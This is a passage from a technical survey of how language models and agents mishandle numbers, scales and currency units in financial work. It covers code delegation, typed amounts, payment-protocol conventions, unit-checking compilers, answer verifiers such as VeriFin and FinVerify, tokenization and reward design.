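| Formula or logic | 85 | 51 |
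| Combining several tables | 76 | 77 |
| Terminology | 47 | 34 |
| All | 536 | 266 |

The paper attributes the 88% fall in arithmetic errors to code, but its ablation suggests a smaller effect. Removing only the code lowered accuracy by 3.67 percentage points, or about 42 questions, far fewer than the 183 arithmetic errors that disappeared. Either other parts of the system prevented some of those errors, or the system still answered some of the questions wrongly for a different reason.

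The "arithmetic" label may also be too broad. In an example from Shu and colleagues, a company's operating expenses rose from $2,847 million to $3,214 million over two years. The compound annual growth rate is about 6.25%, but the model, working in text, divided the total growth by two and got 6.45%. Shu and colleagues call this an arithmetic error, but the model calculated correctly with the wrong formula, so a program using that formula would also return 6.45%.

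Shu and colleagues describe a system that chose the wrong operand when asked what share of revenue came from the Asia-Pacific region. It found the regional revenue of $1,283 million but divided it by $4,892 million, which included sales between the company's own segments, instead of the correct total of $4,731 million. It answered 26.2% instead of 27.1%, and its own check accepted the answer because both totals looked plausible.

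Agents that search for their own data make many errors of this kind. *FinDeepIndicator* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examined 300 failures on questions about financial indicators. It attributes 87.7% to data errors, including unit conversion mistakes (7.6%), and only 2.6% to calculation.

Having a program do the calculations does not solve the problem if the model still has to choose which results to use. *FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gave models program-calculated indicators, either as a full list or through tools that returned an indicator on request. With the tools, GPT-5.4-mini's average score from an LLM judge rose from 4.44 to 4.61 out of 5 on questions about share prices, but fell from 4.77 to 4.42 on questions about company accounts. It scored highest, at 4.77 and 4.90 respectively, when it received only the indicators that experts had selected.

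**Converting twice or not at all.** Splitting extraction from calculation creates a new risk that both stages, or neither, will apply the scale. Suppose the Dutch pump maker's agent reads revenue of 48,620 in thousands of euros and stores it as 48,620,000. If its program then multiplies by 1,000 again, the 2.5% royalty becomes €1,215,500,000. If neither stage converts the figure, the royalty is €1,215.50. Both programs run without an error, so a system that retries only after a crash would accept either amount. Developers can reduce the risk by making one stage responsible for all conversions.

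*Towards Expert Financial QA via Self-Improving RAG* (2026) describes a case in which a model extracted the right digits but did not apply the scale "in millions", so its answer was wrong by a factor of 1,000. An LLM judge flagged the inconsistency and triggered another attempt, which was correct. A calculator would not have helped, because the error was not in the arithmetic.

A model can also misstate a correct result from the code. Yang and colleagues attribute 1.0% of the failures in their study to this. Rajpurohit, Phan and colleagues (2026) built a safeguard against it in *FinVeriQA*. Python calculates every figure, and another program rejects any draft containing a number that isn't in Python's results. After a second rejection, the system uses a fixed template for the answer.

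The safeguard protects the digits but doesn't check what they refer to. In November 2026 the team asked the system how NVIDIA's revenue and margins had changed in the last quarter. It replied that revenue had grown by 7.6% to $7.10 billion. The calculation was right, but the figures came from a sample file for AMD, another chipmaker. The answer also left out the margins, yet it passed the check on the first attempt.

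Some agents type in numbers even when they have code available to calculate them. *FrontierFinance* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were good at extracting information for financial models but consistently failed to build the results from working formulas. Some outputs mixed invented values with valid ones. A typed number in a spreadsheet looks the same as a calculated one unless someone selects the cell.

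### What delegation gains when models calculate well

Handing short calculations to code can add little accuracy for a model as strong as GPT-5. Rajpurohit and colleagues gave models problems such as margins, growth rates and averages, with all the inputs supplied. Mistral-7B, an older small model, got 29% of 100 problems right, and the newer Ministral 3 8B got 72%. GPT-5, using minimal reasoning, answered only the first 50 and missed one. Python scored 100% because it also produced the reference answers.

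GPT-5's 98% accuracy reflects one error in 50, so its true error rate could be as high as about 11%. Even at 2%, a report with 20 calculated figures would have a 33% chance of containing at least one error, if errors are independent. Code costs almost nothing to run, so it is worth using for such calculations even if the model would usually get them right.

Longer reasoning can also improve a model's results. In *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), which asks questions about financial spreadsheets, reasoning before answering raised GPT-5.2's score from 57.7% to 80.4% and Claude Opus 4.6's from 66.7% to 80.2%. But GPT-5.2 produced about 11 times as much text when it reasoned. These gains may also come partly from reading the spreadsheets more carefully.

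Strong models still benefit from code when a problem needs heavy computation. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) reports that access to mathematical software raised Claude Opus 4.8's score on research problems from 66.2% to 73.7%. Few financial ratios need that much computation, but pricing an option or simulating a portfolio can require thousands of steps.

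In most work with filings, arithmetic now causes too few errors for code to raise accuracy much. Guan and colleagues traced at most two of their agents' 190 wrong answers mainly to arithmetic, so perfect calculation would have corrected at most two of the 357 answers. The newest models tested on financial tasks both with and without code, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, date from 2025, and later models may gain even less from code.

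Handing the arithmetic to code also leaves a record of which numbers the model used and what it did with them, which is useful however well the model calculates. A reviewer who sees `48620 * 0.025` can compare 48,620 with the accounts and notice from the header that the figures are in thousands. If the agent reports only a royalty of €1,215.50, the reviewer first has to work out where the number came from.

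## Fixing units in the data and checking claims against it

The program `48620 * 0.025` doesn't record that 48,620 is in thousands of euros. If the number were stored with its scale and currency, software could check them at every step. If a company has already filed labelled figures, a checker can compare an agent's claims with them.

### Typed amounts

A typed amount stores a value with its currency, scale and precision as required fields. The Dutch pump maker's revenue could look like this:

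```
{"value": "48620", "currency": "EUR", "scale": 1000, "rounded_to": 1000}
```

The amount is €48,620,000, and because the company rounded it to the nearest thousand euros, the true revenue is within €500 of that. A program that receives this record can apply the scale itself and raise an error if the amount is added to one in dollars. It can also calculate that the 2.5% royalty is accurate only to within €12.50.

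The fields have to be required, so that the program stops when one is missing. If the program assumes dollars whenever the currency is missing, a lost label causes a silent error again.

Models can still fill a required field with the wrong label. Nandula's test made models state a scale with every value, and about one answer in 19 still had a wrong scale or unit that passed the checks. Having a program copy the label from the source data is safer than having a model fill it in. If only a model can read the label, the record can include the header's exact words so that a reviewer can check the scale against them.

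### Decimal types and minor units

Most programming languages store fractions in binary unless told otherwise. Binary cannot express one tenth exactly, just as decimal notation cannot express one third. Python therefore gives a slightly wrong sum, which its decimal type avoids:

```
0.1 + 0.2                        # 0.30000000000000004
Decimal("0.1") + Decimal("0.2")  # 0.3
```

The error is far smaller than a cent, but it makes a test for exact equality fail, and it can grow to a whole cent. In binary, 4.35 × 100 comes to 434.99999999999994, so a program that converts €4.35 to cents by dropping the fraction gets 434. Decimal types still have to round results such as 10 ÷ 3, and they don't record whether a figure is in thousands, so 48,620 can still be missing its factor of 1,000.

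Payment systems that count in whole minor units avoid fractions, but the number of decimal places varies. The table shows what the integer 1,250,000 means in several currencies and tokens.

| Currency or token | Decimal places | Value of 1,250,000 minor units |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese yen | 0 | ¥1,250,000 |
| US dollar | 2 | $12,500 |
| Kuwaiti dinar | 3 | 1,250 dinars |
| USDC on Solana | 6 | 1.25 USDC |
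| SOL | 9 | 0.00125 SOL |
| Ether | 18 | 0.00000000000125 ether |

Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number only up to about 9 quadrillion. That many wei, ether's minor unit, is less than 1% of one ether, so programs that handle ether need a special integer type or have to pass amounts as text.

### What payment protocols require

In *Under the Hood*, Handa and Gupta (2026) introduce Google's Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), an open standard for purchases through AI agents. The January specification, UCP (2026), gives the format for amounts as "Minor units (cents)", which could mislead a developer, or a model writing code, because the yen has no cents. UCP's clearer *Schema Reference* (2026), from April, tells developers to look up each currency's number of decimal places, and lists two for the US dollar, none for the yen and three for the Kuwaiti dinar.

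Suppose an agent has to pay ¥48,000 through an interface that uses minor units, and treats the yen as if it had cents:

```
{"currency": "JPY", "amount": 4800000}
```

The request passes a format check because it has a valid currency code and a whole number, but it would pay ¥4.8 million, 100 times too much. With "USD" in place of "JPY", the same integer would correctly pay $48,000. Software can catch the error only by comparing the amount with something else, such as the invoice or a spending limit.

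UCP gives agents fewer chances to make this mistake because the seller calculates the price and the total, but the agent still has to read the total correctly. Stripe, a payments company, documents a similar standard called the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which requires a three-letter currency code. Stripe says that once the customer agrees to pay, the agent creates a payment token "set to the amount and seller". An agent that reads a total of 1,299 cents as $1,299 could set the token's amount 100 times too high, and the currency code would still be correct.

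Other interfaces use ordinary decimal amounts. *Monetary fields*, a record of one protocol's design decisions, specifies the form "100.50" with the code "USD" because developers can understand it without documentation. Each convention works well by itself, but an agent that uses both can confuse them. If it copies 10050 from a minor-unit interface into a decimal field, $100.50 becomes $10,050. In the other direction, a field that takes only whole numbers would reject 100.50 but accept 100, turning $100 into $1.

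UCP has stricter rules for quantities of goods than for money. The August 2026 version of UCP's *Checkout Capability* expresses a quantity as a whole number of steps, with a unit and a scale. For example, 275 at scale 2 means 2.75 pounds or 2.75 kilograms, depending on the unit. The document states that "silent conversion is forbidden in both directions."

In its example, an agent orders 2.75 pounds of steel fasteners from a supplier that sells them by the kilogram at $12.99. The supplier may convert the order to 1.25 kilograms and attach a warning, for a total of $16.24, or reject the change with an error that names the correct unit. If the supplier had silently read 275 hundredths of a pound as 275 hundredths of a kilogram, the customer would have paid $35.72 for more than twice the quantity.

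The seller must also round only once, after multiplying price by quantity, and the agent may not substitute its own rounding. But an agent may leave out the unit. The seller then uses its own unit, and the agent has to read the reply to find out what it has ordered. Money amounts have no scale field, so both sides have to infer the number of decimal places from the currency code.

### Compilers that reject mismatched units

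A compiler, which translates a program into a form that a computer can run, can reject faulty code before it runs. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) presents a small research language in which every quantity has a unit. Adding metres to feet is an error even though both are lengths. The programmer has to write the conversion explicitly, and the compiler supplies the factor from a list of declarations. Allen works at the investment firm Two Sigma, but the paper's examples use physical quantities.

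Before the program runs, the compiler also checks that the declarations are consistent. Suppose the declarations are that a yard is 3 feet, a foot is 0.3048 metres and a yard is 0.9 metres. The first two make a yard 0.9144 metres, so at least one declaration is wrong and the compiler rejects them all. It also rejects a list that lacks a conversion factor the program might need. Once the code has passed, the compiler can remove the units from the stored values, and Allen proves that this doesn't change any result.

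The same approach could work for money. If code declared euros and dollars as different units, a compiler would reject code that added $6 billion of debt to a market value of €10 billion. It would also have rejected Moonwell's faulty oracle, which returned ether per cbETH where the lender needed dollars per cbETH, if the developers had declared both units.

Allen's consistency check allows no tolerance, so it would reject a table that listed 1.20 dollars per euro, 150 yen per dollar and the market's quote of 180.1 yen per euro, because the first two rates imply 180 yen per euro. Programmers could avoid this by calculating every rate from a single base currency. The compiler cannot check whether a rate is from the right date.

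Allen's analysis traces which conversion factors affect a program's result, so it can show where a wrong rate would matter. If a program converts two dollar amounts to euros and divides one by the other, the rate cancels out, and a mistake in it cannot change the answer. If the program reports the converted revenue, the analysis flags the dollar–euro rate as a possible source of error.

*Decidable By Construction* (Haynes, 2026) describes a compiler design that infers most units, so programmers do not have to write out every one. The compiler accepts a formula that subtracts mass times acceleration from a force, but rejects it if velocity replaces acceleration. This could suit code written by language models, since a model can use the error message to revise a rejected program. But if a model declares 48,620 as euros when the accounts are in thousands of euros, the compiler still accepts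 the program, because every later step is consistent with that declaration.

### Converting once

Even with correct labels, a system can convert an amount twice or not at all. In *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, Yuan and Ramanathan (2026) measured this problem in their system for collecting published limits on how strongly dark matter can interact with ordinary matter. Most papers show these limits as curves, but the quantity plotted varies between papers. One may plot an interaction strength and another its square.

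In the system's fixed pipeline, a model read the curve, and a registry of reviewed formulas converted it to a standard quantity. At first the model could convert values too. On a paper that plotted the squared strength, sometimes the model and the registry both took the square root, and sometimes neither did. Either mistake made a correctly read curve wrong by about eight powers of ten. Yuan and Ramanathan then told the model to return the values exactly as plotted and left all conversion to the registry. The error on that paper fell to 0.04 powers of ten, or about 10%.

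The model still sometimes converted values before returning them, so the registry also checks whether the numbers are plausible for the quantity given in the model's output. In one case this check prevented an error of a factor of a million. An accounting system could also flag a revenue of 48,620,000 "in thousands of euros" from a small pump maker, because that would be €48.6 billion.

When one component does all the conversions, a mistake in it also affects every result. The project's benchmark would not reveal a mistake that multiplied the extracted and reference curves by the same wrong factor, since the difference between them would stay the same. Yuan and Ramanathan therefore test the formulas separately against the code and the literature.

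Yuan and Ramanathan also tried an agent that read the papers and converted the values itself, instead of relying on a fixed program. With Claude Fable 5, 52.6% of the agent's curves met the standard for accuracy and coverage, compared with 20.9% for the pipeline. The two systems differed in many ways, including how they read figures, so the gap doesn't reflect conversion alone. But for one paper, the pipeline quoted the right equation and left the values unconverted, while the agent applied it.

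### How VeriFin checks an answer

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, treat a model's answer as an unproven claim and recalculate the number from the company's XBRL data, the format with which Farr and colleagues' model made almost no scale errors. Suppose a model has to find Apple's total operating expenses for fiscal 2025. VeriFin checks its answer in five steps:

1. A language model works out what the question needs. Here, that is the year's research costs and its selling and administrative costs, in millions of dollars.
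2. A program matches each item to an XBRL concept. It looks first at the company's calculation links, which are part of the filing and list the items that make up each total. If they don't settle the matter, it tries a prepared list of concepts and then compares the row labels.
3. The program finds a filed fact with the right concept, period and unit, and converts it to the scale in the question. It uses the filed values, 34,550 and 27,601, even if the model has read something else.
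4. The formula has to come from somewhere other than the answer. It can come from the question, the calculation links, a registry of financial metrics or a definition in the filing. Apple's links show that the two costs add up to the total.
5. A solver called Z3 tests whether a set of equations and inequalities can all be true at once.

For a claimed answer *v*, these conditions are:

*x*₁ = 34,550, *x*₂ = 27,601, *t* = *x*₁ + *x*₂, |*t* − *v*| ≤ 0.5

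VeriFin accepts the claim if they can all hold, as they do for 62,151, and rejects it if they cannot. It abstains if it doesn't find a required fact or a supported formula.

The tolerance is half a unit in the last digit the filing reports, which for Apple is half a million dollars. Claude's figure for Exxon Mobil's current debt was $63 million too low, so if VeriFin chose the right concept, it would reject the figure. VeriFin would also reject "$62.2 billion" for Apple, which many readers would consider a fair rounding.

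### VeriFin's results

Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling, a set of 600 questions from the annual reports of 28 US companies. Each question asks for a total they had removed from the statement. They also used 67 questions from FinanceBench and 403 from TAT-DQA, another set of questions about financial reports. The table compares VeriFin with an LLM judge on the same answers from two of the six models they tested.

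| Answers from | Questions | Wrong answers accepted by the judge | Wrong answers accepted by VeriFin | Correct answers rejected by VeriFin | Abstentions by VeriFin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | XBRLFiling (600) | 87 | 0 | 63 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B | FinanceBench (67) | 23 | 0 | 8 | 15 |
| Qwen3-30B | TAT-DQA (403) | 44 | 0 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-5.5 | XBRLFiling (600) | 1 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | FinanceBench (67) | 9 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
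| GPT-5.5 | TAT-DQA (403) | 31 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

For Qwen3-30B's answers to the 600 questions, VeriFin reduced false accepts from 87 to zero. It also accepted 304 correct answers, compared with 166 for the judge. FinDVer and VerifierFC, two earlier checkers that rely on language models, accepted 34 and 27 wrong answers respectively.

VeriFin was much less useful for GPT-5.5 on these questions. At most three of its 600 answers were wrong, and the judge accepted one of them. VeriFin accepted none, but it rejected 37 correct answers. A firm would have to decide whether stopping one to three errors is worth 37 false alarms. VeriFin was more useful on the other two sets, where GPT-5.5 made more mistakes.

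VeriFin accepted no wrong answers from any of the six models on any of the three sets. This is weak evidence where it accepted few answers. It accepted only ten of Llama-3.1-8B's answers on FinanceBench, so its true precision there could be as low as 69%. It accepted 560 of GPT-5.5's answers on XBRLFiling, which puts the lower limit there at 99.3%.

The 600 questions also suit VeriFin particularly well because Hall and colleagues created them from companies' calculation links, and VeriFin can use the same links to find the formula. On FinanceBench, where many questions need a definition or an interpretation, VeriFin reached a decision on only 49% to 82% of the answers, depending on the model. On TAT-DQA, it did so on 62% to 80%.

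Hall and colleagues found that VeriFin sometimes misread the question in the same ways as the models it was checking. It compared one correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026, and in another it mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value. Such mistakes usually lead to a false rejection, because a correct answer rarely matches a wrong calculation. But if the model and VeriFin used the same wrong year, their numbers would match and VeriFin would accept the error.

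When VeriFin rejects an answer, it identifies the facts and the formula that conflict with that answer, which can help the model correct itself. With this feedback, Qwen3-30B corrected 46.3% of its rejected answers on the first attempt, compared with 6.5% when it was only told to try again. Hall and colleagues measured the two rates on different sets of answers, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap.

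### FinVerify's five protocols

FinVerify, by Guan and colleagues, uses VeriFin's method as one part of a broader check. It has five protocols, based on the team's study of 190 wrong answers:

- Temporal integrity tests whether each cited document was public by the date that the question assumes.
- Source fidelity tests whether the numbers appear in the evidence and agree with any filed facts.
- Comparability tests whether the figures match in period, company, unit, scale and accounting basis, and whether the answer is in the unit requested.
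- Accounting integrity repeats the calculation and applies any accounting identities that the company has filed.
- Financial-model fidelity compares the formula with the definition in the question or with a standard one.

In FinVerify, a language model first fills in the period, unit and scale of each figure and quotes the evidence for it. A program discards any quotation that is not in the evidence or does not contain the number. Fixed rules then decide which protocols apply. FinVerify accepts an answer only if it passes all of them, rejects it if one proves a violation, and otherwise abstains. The language model can still assign the wrong unit to a genuine quotation, and Guan and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

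In one case, a model gave Texas Instruments' current assets as $8,946 million. It had correctly added four numbers from the filing, so several checks passed. The company's calculation links list five items, including $4,804 million of inventory that the model had left out. The correct total was $13,750 million, so FinVerify rejected the answer.

FinVerify's solver accepts a value if it matches as stated or after being multiplied or divided by 100. On its own, this rule would let through the same hundredfold errors as a lenient grader. The comparability protocol therefore checks the percentage form separately, and fails an answer if the agent multiplied it by 100 when the question did not ask for a percentage.

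### FinVerify's results

Guan and colleagues tested FinVerify on five benchmarks. The table's "No check", "LLM judge" and "FinVerify" columns show the percentage of accepted answers that were correct.

| Benchmark (answers) | No check | LLM judge | FinVerify | Wrong answers accepted by FinVerify | Correct answers rejected by FinVerify | Abstentions by FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling (600) | 83.9% | 98.4% | 99.8% | 1 | 17 | 4 |
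| FinanceBench (67) | 67.2% | 69.7% | 87.9% | 4 | 6 | 17 |
| Snorkel AI's agent answers (357) | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% | 21 | 65 | 67 |
| FinQA (600) | 83.9% | 85.2% | 89.0% | 49 | 46 | 83 |
| TAT-QA (600) | 90.9% | 93.1% | 92.1% | 43 | 13 | 39 |

FinVerify worked best on XBRLFiling, where it could look up filed facts. For FinQA and TAT-QA it had only a passage and a table, and it missed most of the errors. On TAT-QA it accepted 43 of the 54 wrong numbers and rejected four. The answers the judge accepted were slightly more reliable there, but the judge rejected 338 of 541 correct answers, which would make it impractical for most work.

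The judge was at a disadvantage in these comparisons because it had no access to the full SEC filings or, for the agent answers, the tables behind them. Every language-model step used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The team developed the five protocols from the same agent answers it then used to test FinVerify, so FinVerify may do worse on new ones.

Guan and colleagues report no figures for individual protocols, so it is unclear how many unit errors FinVerify catches. It can't catch many in the agent answers, because mismatches of every kind, including units, were the main cause of only eight of the 190 errors.

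VeriFin and FinVerify checked Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the 600 XBRLFiling questions. VeriFin accepted 455 correct answers and no wrong ones, while FinVerify accepted 484 correct answers and one wrong one. If a person needs ten minutes to review each answer that a checker does not accept, FinVerify's 30 extra acceptances save five hours of review but include one wrong answer.

### Checking longer answers with FinGround

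VeriFin checks numerical answers, but an agent's report may contain dozens of claims in ordinary sentences. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) splits such answers into single claims and sorts them into six types: numbers, dates, facts about a company, comparisons, references to regulations, and calculated figures. For a number, it compares the value, unit, period and company with table cells. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it chooses one of 47 formula templates, finds the inputs and repeats the calculation with a tolerance of 0.5%. It then rewrites any claim the evidence does not support and adds a citation.

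With the same search results, 11.3% of GPT-4o's claims on FinQA lacked support or contradicted the evidence, compared with 3.6% of FinGround's, a 68% reduction. But FinGround did not answer more questions correctly (75.1%, compared with 75.8% for GPT-4o). A claim can agree with the documents and still give the wrong answer, for example if it accurately reports the wrong line of the accounts.

FinGround is weakest on small errors. Its detector found 90.2% of unsupported claims overall, but only 71.4% of wrong values that were within 5% of the truth. Early rounding often causes errors of this size. In a sample of 300 claims that FinGround rewrote, 4.1% contained a new error, so a firm might prefer the mode that removes unsupported claims without replacing them.

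In a four-week trial at a financial firm, 24 analysts put 1,847 questions to the system and reported 27 errors it had missed. More than half were in calculated figures whose inputs were outside the passages the search had found. The analysts may have missed other errors, because nobody checked every answer independently.

### Wrong labels, missing labels and abstentions

Guo and colleagues warn that a "supported" claim is consistent with its source, which may be wrong. One company mentioned earlier printed $78 million on the page but entered $78 in its XBRL data. A checker that uses the data as its reference would reject the correct answer of $78 million and accept $78. To catch the error, a firm would have to compare the data with the page or apply a range limit before using the data this way.

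Other kinds of data have the same problem. Yuan and Ramanathan found files whose headers named one physical quantity while the values could only belong to another. In those cases their system relies on the values, which works because the two quantities have very different ranges. It would not work for a dollar amount labelled as euros, because amounts in the two currencies have similar ranges.

Invoices, contracts and emails usually state amounts only in text, without machine-readable labels, so a model has to read the unit before any program can check it. Hall and colleagues included only the TAT-DQA questions they could match to an SEC filing with XBRL data. VeriFin would therefore abstain far more often on a typical company's paperwork than it did in their tests.

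On TAT-DQA, VeriFin accepted 282 of GPT-5.5's 403 answers, leaving 121 (30%) for a person to review, including 80 on which it abstained. The judge had accepted 31 wrong answers from this set, and VeriFin rejected at most 13 wrong ones, so at least 18 of the 80 must have been wrong. If a firm let the abstentions through because GPT-5.5 is usually right, more than one in five of those answers would be wrong.

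## Training models to handle numbers and units

Where amounts have no machine-readable labels, training can make a model better at reading the unit from the text and at the arithmetic that follows. Developers can change how a model receives digits, fine-tune it on worked financial problems, or use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

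### How digits become tokens

Before a model processes a number, a program called a tokenizer splits the digits into tokens. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) explains that Qwen models and early Llama models have one token per digit. Newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a token for every number of one to three digits.

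According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 groups digits from the left. It splits 48620 into 486 and 20, but 486200 into 486 and 200. The token 486 is worth 48,600 in the first number and 486,000 in the second, so the model needs the number's length to determine the token's value. Adding commas makes the groups start from the right. *A Triadic Suffix Tokenization Scheme for Numerical Reasoning* (2026) cites studies in which this improved integer arithmetic by up to 20%.

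*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) points out that single-digit tokens also let a model work out an answer one digit at a time, instead of several digits in one step as multi-digit tokens require.

Some researchers give the model the size of each number directly. Dutulescu's team puts a special token before each number and calculates that token's internal representation from the number's value. This improved results on arithmetic tests. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings* (2025), Kreitner, Hager and colleagues replace all of a number's digits with one token that holds the number in binary floating-point form. Small models trained this way learned basic arithmetic almost perfectly. With ordinary tokens, frontier models from 2025 could compare, sort and add almost without error, but a harder calculation, such as a division, could take them 5,000 to 30,000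 tokens of reasoning.

These tests used bare numbers, not financial documents. A better encoding also cannot supply a missing scale. The Dutch pump maker's 48,620 has the same tokens whether it is reported in thousands or millions of euros. A token calculated from the number's value would represent 48,620, not 48.62 million, unless a program had applied the scale first.

### Fine-tuning on worked problems

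Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the desired output. Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) give the clearest evidence on scale in *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, because they count scale errors separately. They used TAT-QA, a dataset whose answers have a field for the scale.

The team gave a large Qwen2.5 model, the teacher, each training question with its worked solution, and the teacher wrote a Python program that returned an answer and a scale. The team kept the program only if both were correct. This left 5,190 of 6,603 examples, which the team used to train a 7-billion-parameter student model. The student then made five attempts at each question the teacher had failed. The team added the student's correct programs to the training data and trained again. The table shows the results for the better of two versions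 of the student on 831 test questions.

| What was wrong | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Only the scale | 122 | 22 |
| Only the answer | 224 | 54 |
| Both, or no usable output | 99 | 32 |
| All errors | 445 | 108 |

Errors in the scale alone fell from 14.7% of answers to 2.6%, a slightly steeper fall than for errors as a whole. But the student may have learned TAT-QA's conventions in addition to how to read a header. For one question about an average inflation rate, the expected answer is 2.9 with the scale "percent". A model that writes 2.9 and leaves the scale blank may still have interpreted the figure correctly. Dong and colleagues did not test the student on another set of reports.

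Precise arithmetic is harder to teach a small model. In *BankMathBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on questions about deposits, savings and loans. In one version the model did all the arithmetic itself, and in the other a calculator filled in the result of each formula. The table shows the percentage of English questions that Qwen3-8B answered exactly right.

| Questions | Untrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with calculator |
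|---|---|---|---|
| One product | 21.6 | 66.2 | 85.2 |
| Comparison of two products | 5.0 | 9.2 | 92.7 |
| Several conditions | 0.5 | 1.8 | 74.0 |

On the hardest questions, fine-tuning alone hardly raised the score, but it cut the median error from 100% to 1.9%, so at least half of the answers would pass a 5% tolerance. The model had apparently learned to set up the calculation but not to carry it out precisely. Lee and colleagues did not give the calculator to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, so their results don't show how much the calculator alone would help.

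Fine-tuning can also improve a model's ability to find errors in financial documents. He et al. trained Qwen3-14B for this task, and its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are correct, rose from 43.2% to 53.9%.

Ordinary fine-tuning gives every token of the example answer the same weight. The word "million" may be one token among hundreds, so getting it wrong adds little to the training loss. *FinixDoc* (2026), which describes a model for transcribing financial documents, similarly argues that serious errors are concentrated in places such as amounts, dates and ID numbers, and that general measures of text similarity do not capture them well. The model's developers therefore added reinforcement learning, with rewards for accurate text, layout detection and reading order.

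### What a reward can teach

Rewarding a model for correct final answers can correct mistakes that remain after fine-tuning. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in which a fine-tuned model correctly calculated a price-earnings ratio of 10, then gave the answer as 100. A final-answer reward would count this as a failure.

The team used GRPO, a common method in which the model answers the same question several times and a program or another model gives each answer a reward. Training makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage, *A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − *r̄*)/*s*, where *r*ᵢ is the answer's reward, and *r̄* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If all the answers get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

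Suppose a model is asked how much the pump maker's revenue grew when it rose from €42.28 million to €48.62 million, and the reference answer is 15%. The table shows the advantages of the model's four answers under three rules. The first rule accepts an answer within 0.5% of the reference, either as given or after being multiplied or divided by 100. The second requires an exact match. The third requires the right percentage form but allows a difference of 0.5%.

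| Answer | Ignores factors of 100 | Exact match | Right form, 0.5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | +1.73 | +1 |
| 14.995% | 0 | −0.58 | +1 |
| 0.15% | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |
| 1,500% | 0 | −0.58 | −1 |

The first rule rewards 15% and 1,500% equally. Exact matching discourages 14.995% as strongly as 1,500%, even though 14.995% is closer to the true growth rate than 15% is. This is an inference from the formula, and none of these studies tested it by training the same model under different rules and counting its unit errors.

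Published work uses different rewards. Liu and colleagues used an LLM judge with instructions to accept 98% for 0.98, because they are equal, and 1.98 for 2, because it rounds to 2. Taken literally, the second instruction would also allow 1.6 for 2. The judge's input did not include the question, so if a reference answer was just 15, the judge could not distinguish 15% from €15. However, when the team added the question to the input of the judge that filtered its training data, that judge's error rate rose from 0.4% to 8%.

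*DianJin-R1* (2025) describes an exact-match reward used for multiple-choice questions, where rounding isn't an issue. For Fin-o1, another finance model, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists rewards for accuracy, format, logical consistency and length, with no separate reward for units.

A reward can also shrink gradually as the error grows, as in *BigCharts-R1* (2025), which trains models to read charts. A simple version is 1/(1 + *e*), where *e* is the relative error. If the correct answer is 15%, an answer of 14.995% scores almost 1 and 1,500% scores only 0.01, but 0.15% still scores 0.50 because a positive answer that is too small can never be more than 100% off. Measuring the error by how many times too large or too small the answer is would treat both hundredfold mistakes alike.

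Cao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Data Value in Finance*, come closest to testing reward design. They trained the same model on about 6,000 questions, once with rewards based on fixed matching rules and once with rewards from a judge. Training with the judge produced a higher score on FinQA (75.0% against 72.1%), about the same score on TAT-QA, and a lower score on ConvFinQA, which has follow-up questions (75.0% against 80.2%). They did not count unit errors separately.

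### Finance-trained models on other tests

Liu's team reports that Fin-R1 scored 76% on FinQA and 85% on ConvFinQA, compared with 60% and 66% for Qwen2.5-7B, the model it started from. Cao and colleagues tested both models again and found much smaller differences. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in their tests, along with the results of their own training.

| Model | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
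|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.6 | 72.1 | 81.5 |
| Fin-R1 | 67.7 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 73.8 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.2 | 78.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 69.8 | 78.3 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 80.4 | 89.3 |

Fin-R1's training data included thousands of questions from FinQA and ConvFinQA but none from TAT-QA, where it did slightly worse than the original model. Its training may therefore have helped mainly with the kinds of question it included. The two teams also used different judges, which could explain part of the gap between their results.

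Fin-o1 has done poorly on several tests. Zhao and colleagues found it slightly less accurate than Qwen3-8B on their Cognitive Complexity Benchmark, though they give no figures for Fin-o1. Qwen3-8B itself got only 1.7% of calculations across statements right when it worked in text. On Lee's banking questions, Fin-o1 scored between 0.3% and 3.3%.

Fin-o1-14B had the best score on FinAuditing's calculation task, at 13.86%. Wang and colleagues reported a 9% rate of calculation errors and a 71% rate of layout failures for the model on this task, so the score may understate how well it calculates. It scored zero on the benchmark's other two tasks, which involve mislabelled items and faulty relationships between items.

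### Training compared with newer models

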